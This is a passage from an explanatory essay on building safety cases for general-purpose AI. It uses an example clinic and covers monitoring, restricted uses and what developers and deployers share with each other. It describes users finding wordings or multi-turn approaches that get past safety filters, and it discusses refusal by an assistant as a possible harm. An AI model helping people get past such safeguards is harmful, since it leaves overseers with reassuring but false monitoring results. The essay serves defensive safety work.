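People who misuse AI can likewise learn what a safeguard measures and change their requests. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models and found that attackers' success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points between single messages and conversations for more than half of them, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worked with law enforcement and policy experts to build multi-turn tests for romance scams, impersonation of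 chief executives and identity theft, described in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*.

Adaptation breaks monitoring and verification, because both can keep giving reassuring results after users find a way around a safeguard. Suppose a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month and a filter flags 950. Then the people behind half of the requests learn a wording that always gets past it, so the filter flags only 475 a month. The filter would still catch 95% of requests if the developer repeated its original test, and the fall in alerts would look like a fall in misuse.

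People can adapt to a system without bad intentions. A patient who thinks his chest pain is harmless and only wants his prescription may learn to answer "no" when the clinic's website asks about it. Others may discover that mentioning a tight chest gets their message opened within 30 minutes. The clinic could check for this by calling a few patients each month and asking whether they answered accurately.

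Developers can also test more like an adversary. OpenAI gives AI auditing agents considerable computing power to search for ways its models might misbehave. The agents change the task or the environment, observe what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. When they find a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company checks the finding and adds a new test. This helps keep the tests current, but the agents may still try different things from the people who use the model.

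### What the possible solutions cost

The simplest solution is for the clinic to let the tool draft replies only about repeat prescriptions and appointments. If these made up 120 of its 200 daily replies, staff would have to write the other 80 themselves, which would take nearly seven hours a day at five minutes each. The clinic would also need software to decide which messages qualify, and that software could still accept a prescription request that mentions chest pain.

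The developer of a public assistant would lose much more by restricting it. Writing in the terms of service that the assistant is not for medical or emotional support wouldn't help much, because people would still use it that way, just as they use dry soup mix to make dip. A refusal can also do harm. Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

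A developer could instead write a separate safety case for each use, which would keep the narrow scope that makes HACCP work. But if each of the 165 work activities took a team two weeks, the team would need more than six years, and work makes up only about a third of messages. Covering only the ten most common activities would leave out nearly half of the work messages. Separate cases make more sense for uses where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as a clinic's, even if those uses are rare.

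A safety case based on what the model cannot do covers every use at once. If a model can't help with a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether a student, a novelist or a terrorist asks. But the argument stops holding when models improve, as has happened with OpenAI's best models in cybersecurity. It also doesn't apply to hazards that require little ability, since even a weak model can encourage a suicidal person or write the wrong dose.

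The remaining option is to watch live use for new hazards and add them to the list. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is good evidence that watching live use can find hazards missing from a list.

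The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out hazards that both miss. The method also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, which would be 100,000 in every ten million. More importantly, Claude makes the assessment after it has responded, so someone has to encounter each new hazard before the developer can learn of it. If the hazard is rare, many people may encounter it before the method first detects it. This delay may be acceptable for a confusing answer about a contract, but not for help towards a weapon.

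The clinic can do some of this by hand. If a clinician spent an hour each month reading the messages of the ten patients who wrote most often, she would soon find the man who writes about his divorce. She could then call him, and the clinic could add dependence on the message service to its list of hazards.

A developer of a general-purpose model will probably need all four approaches. It could rely on inability or strong safeguards for catastrophic hazards, write separate cases for uses where errors are especially dangerous, restrict the few uses it cannot make safe enough, and monitor the rest. For the uses it only monitors, it can claim that it would find and correct certain kinds of problem within a stated time, but not that it has controlled every significant hazard.

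### What the developer and the deployer must tell each other

The developer may know that its model becomes less reliable in long conversations, and the clinic may know that one of its patients writes every night, but neither has enough information on its own to recognise the hazard. The developer sees the model's training, its test results and the problems that many customers have reported, while the deployer sees who uses the system, what else it connects to, and what happens after it gives an answer.

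They could share this knowledge in the way ISO 26262 sets out for car parts. A supplier that doesn't know which car its part will go into writes down its assumptions about the car, and the car maker checks whether they are true. The table applies the same idea to a general-purpose model.

| Subject | What the developer should tell the deployer | What the deployer should tell the developer |
|---|---|---|
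| Users and tasks | Which groups, languages and tasks it has tested, with a separate result for each | Who uses the system and for what, including people at high risk |
| Conversations | How the failure rate changes as conversations get longer | How long conversations last, and whether the model can see earlier messages |
| Data and tools | Which search systems and tools it tested with the model | Which documents, tools and instructions the deployer has added |
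| Safeguards | What its safeguards cover, and which checks it expects the deployer to make | Which of those checks it makes, and how often they find a mistake |
| Problems | Known failures and planned changes | Incidents and near misses, with enough detail to reproduce them |

The clinic would learn more from the separate results than from an overall score. If the developer reported a 0.1% failure rate overall but only 50 test messages in Polish, the clinic would know to run its own tests before letting the tool answer Polish-speaking patients.

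The developer and the clinic both have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. An attacker could use a detailed description of a safeguard's weakness, so the developer might disclose how often the safeguard fails without revealing the wording that defeats it. The clinic must protect its patients' privacy, but it could send an invented message that causes the same error. A developer with a million deployers can't read a long report from each one, so it would need a standard form and a quick way to pick out serious incidents.

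Consumer assistants are harder to analyze for hazards because the developer can't see the setting, even though it is often also the deployer. OpenAI builds and runs ChatGPT, but it doesn't know whether a user is alone or has slept unless the user mentions it. A workplace can assign someone to check the model's answers, while a person at home at three in the morning usually has nobody to do so.

The developer and the deployer should therefore each assume that any safeguard or test the other hasn't reported doesn't exist. If a deployer doesn't say whether anyone reviews the model's medical advice, the developer should assume that nobody does. If the developer hasn't reported any tests of conversations that last for weeks, the clinic should treat the man's nightly messages as an untested use and have a person reply to him.
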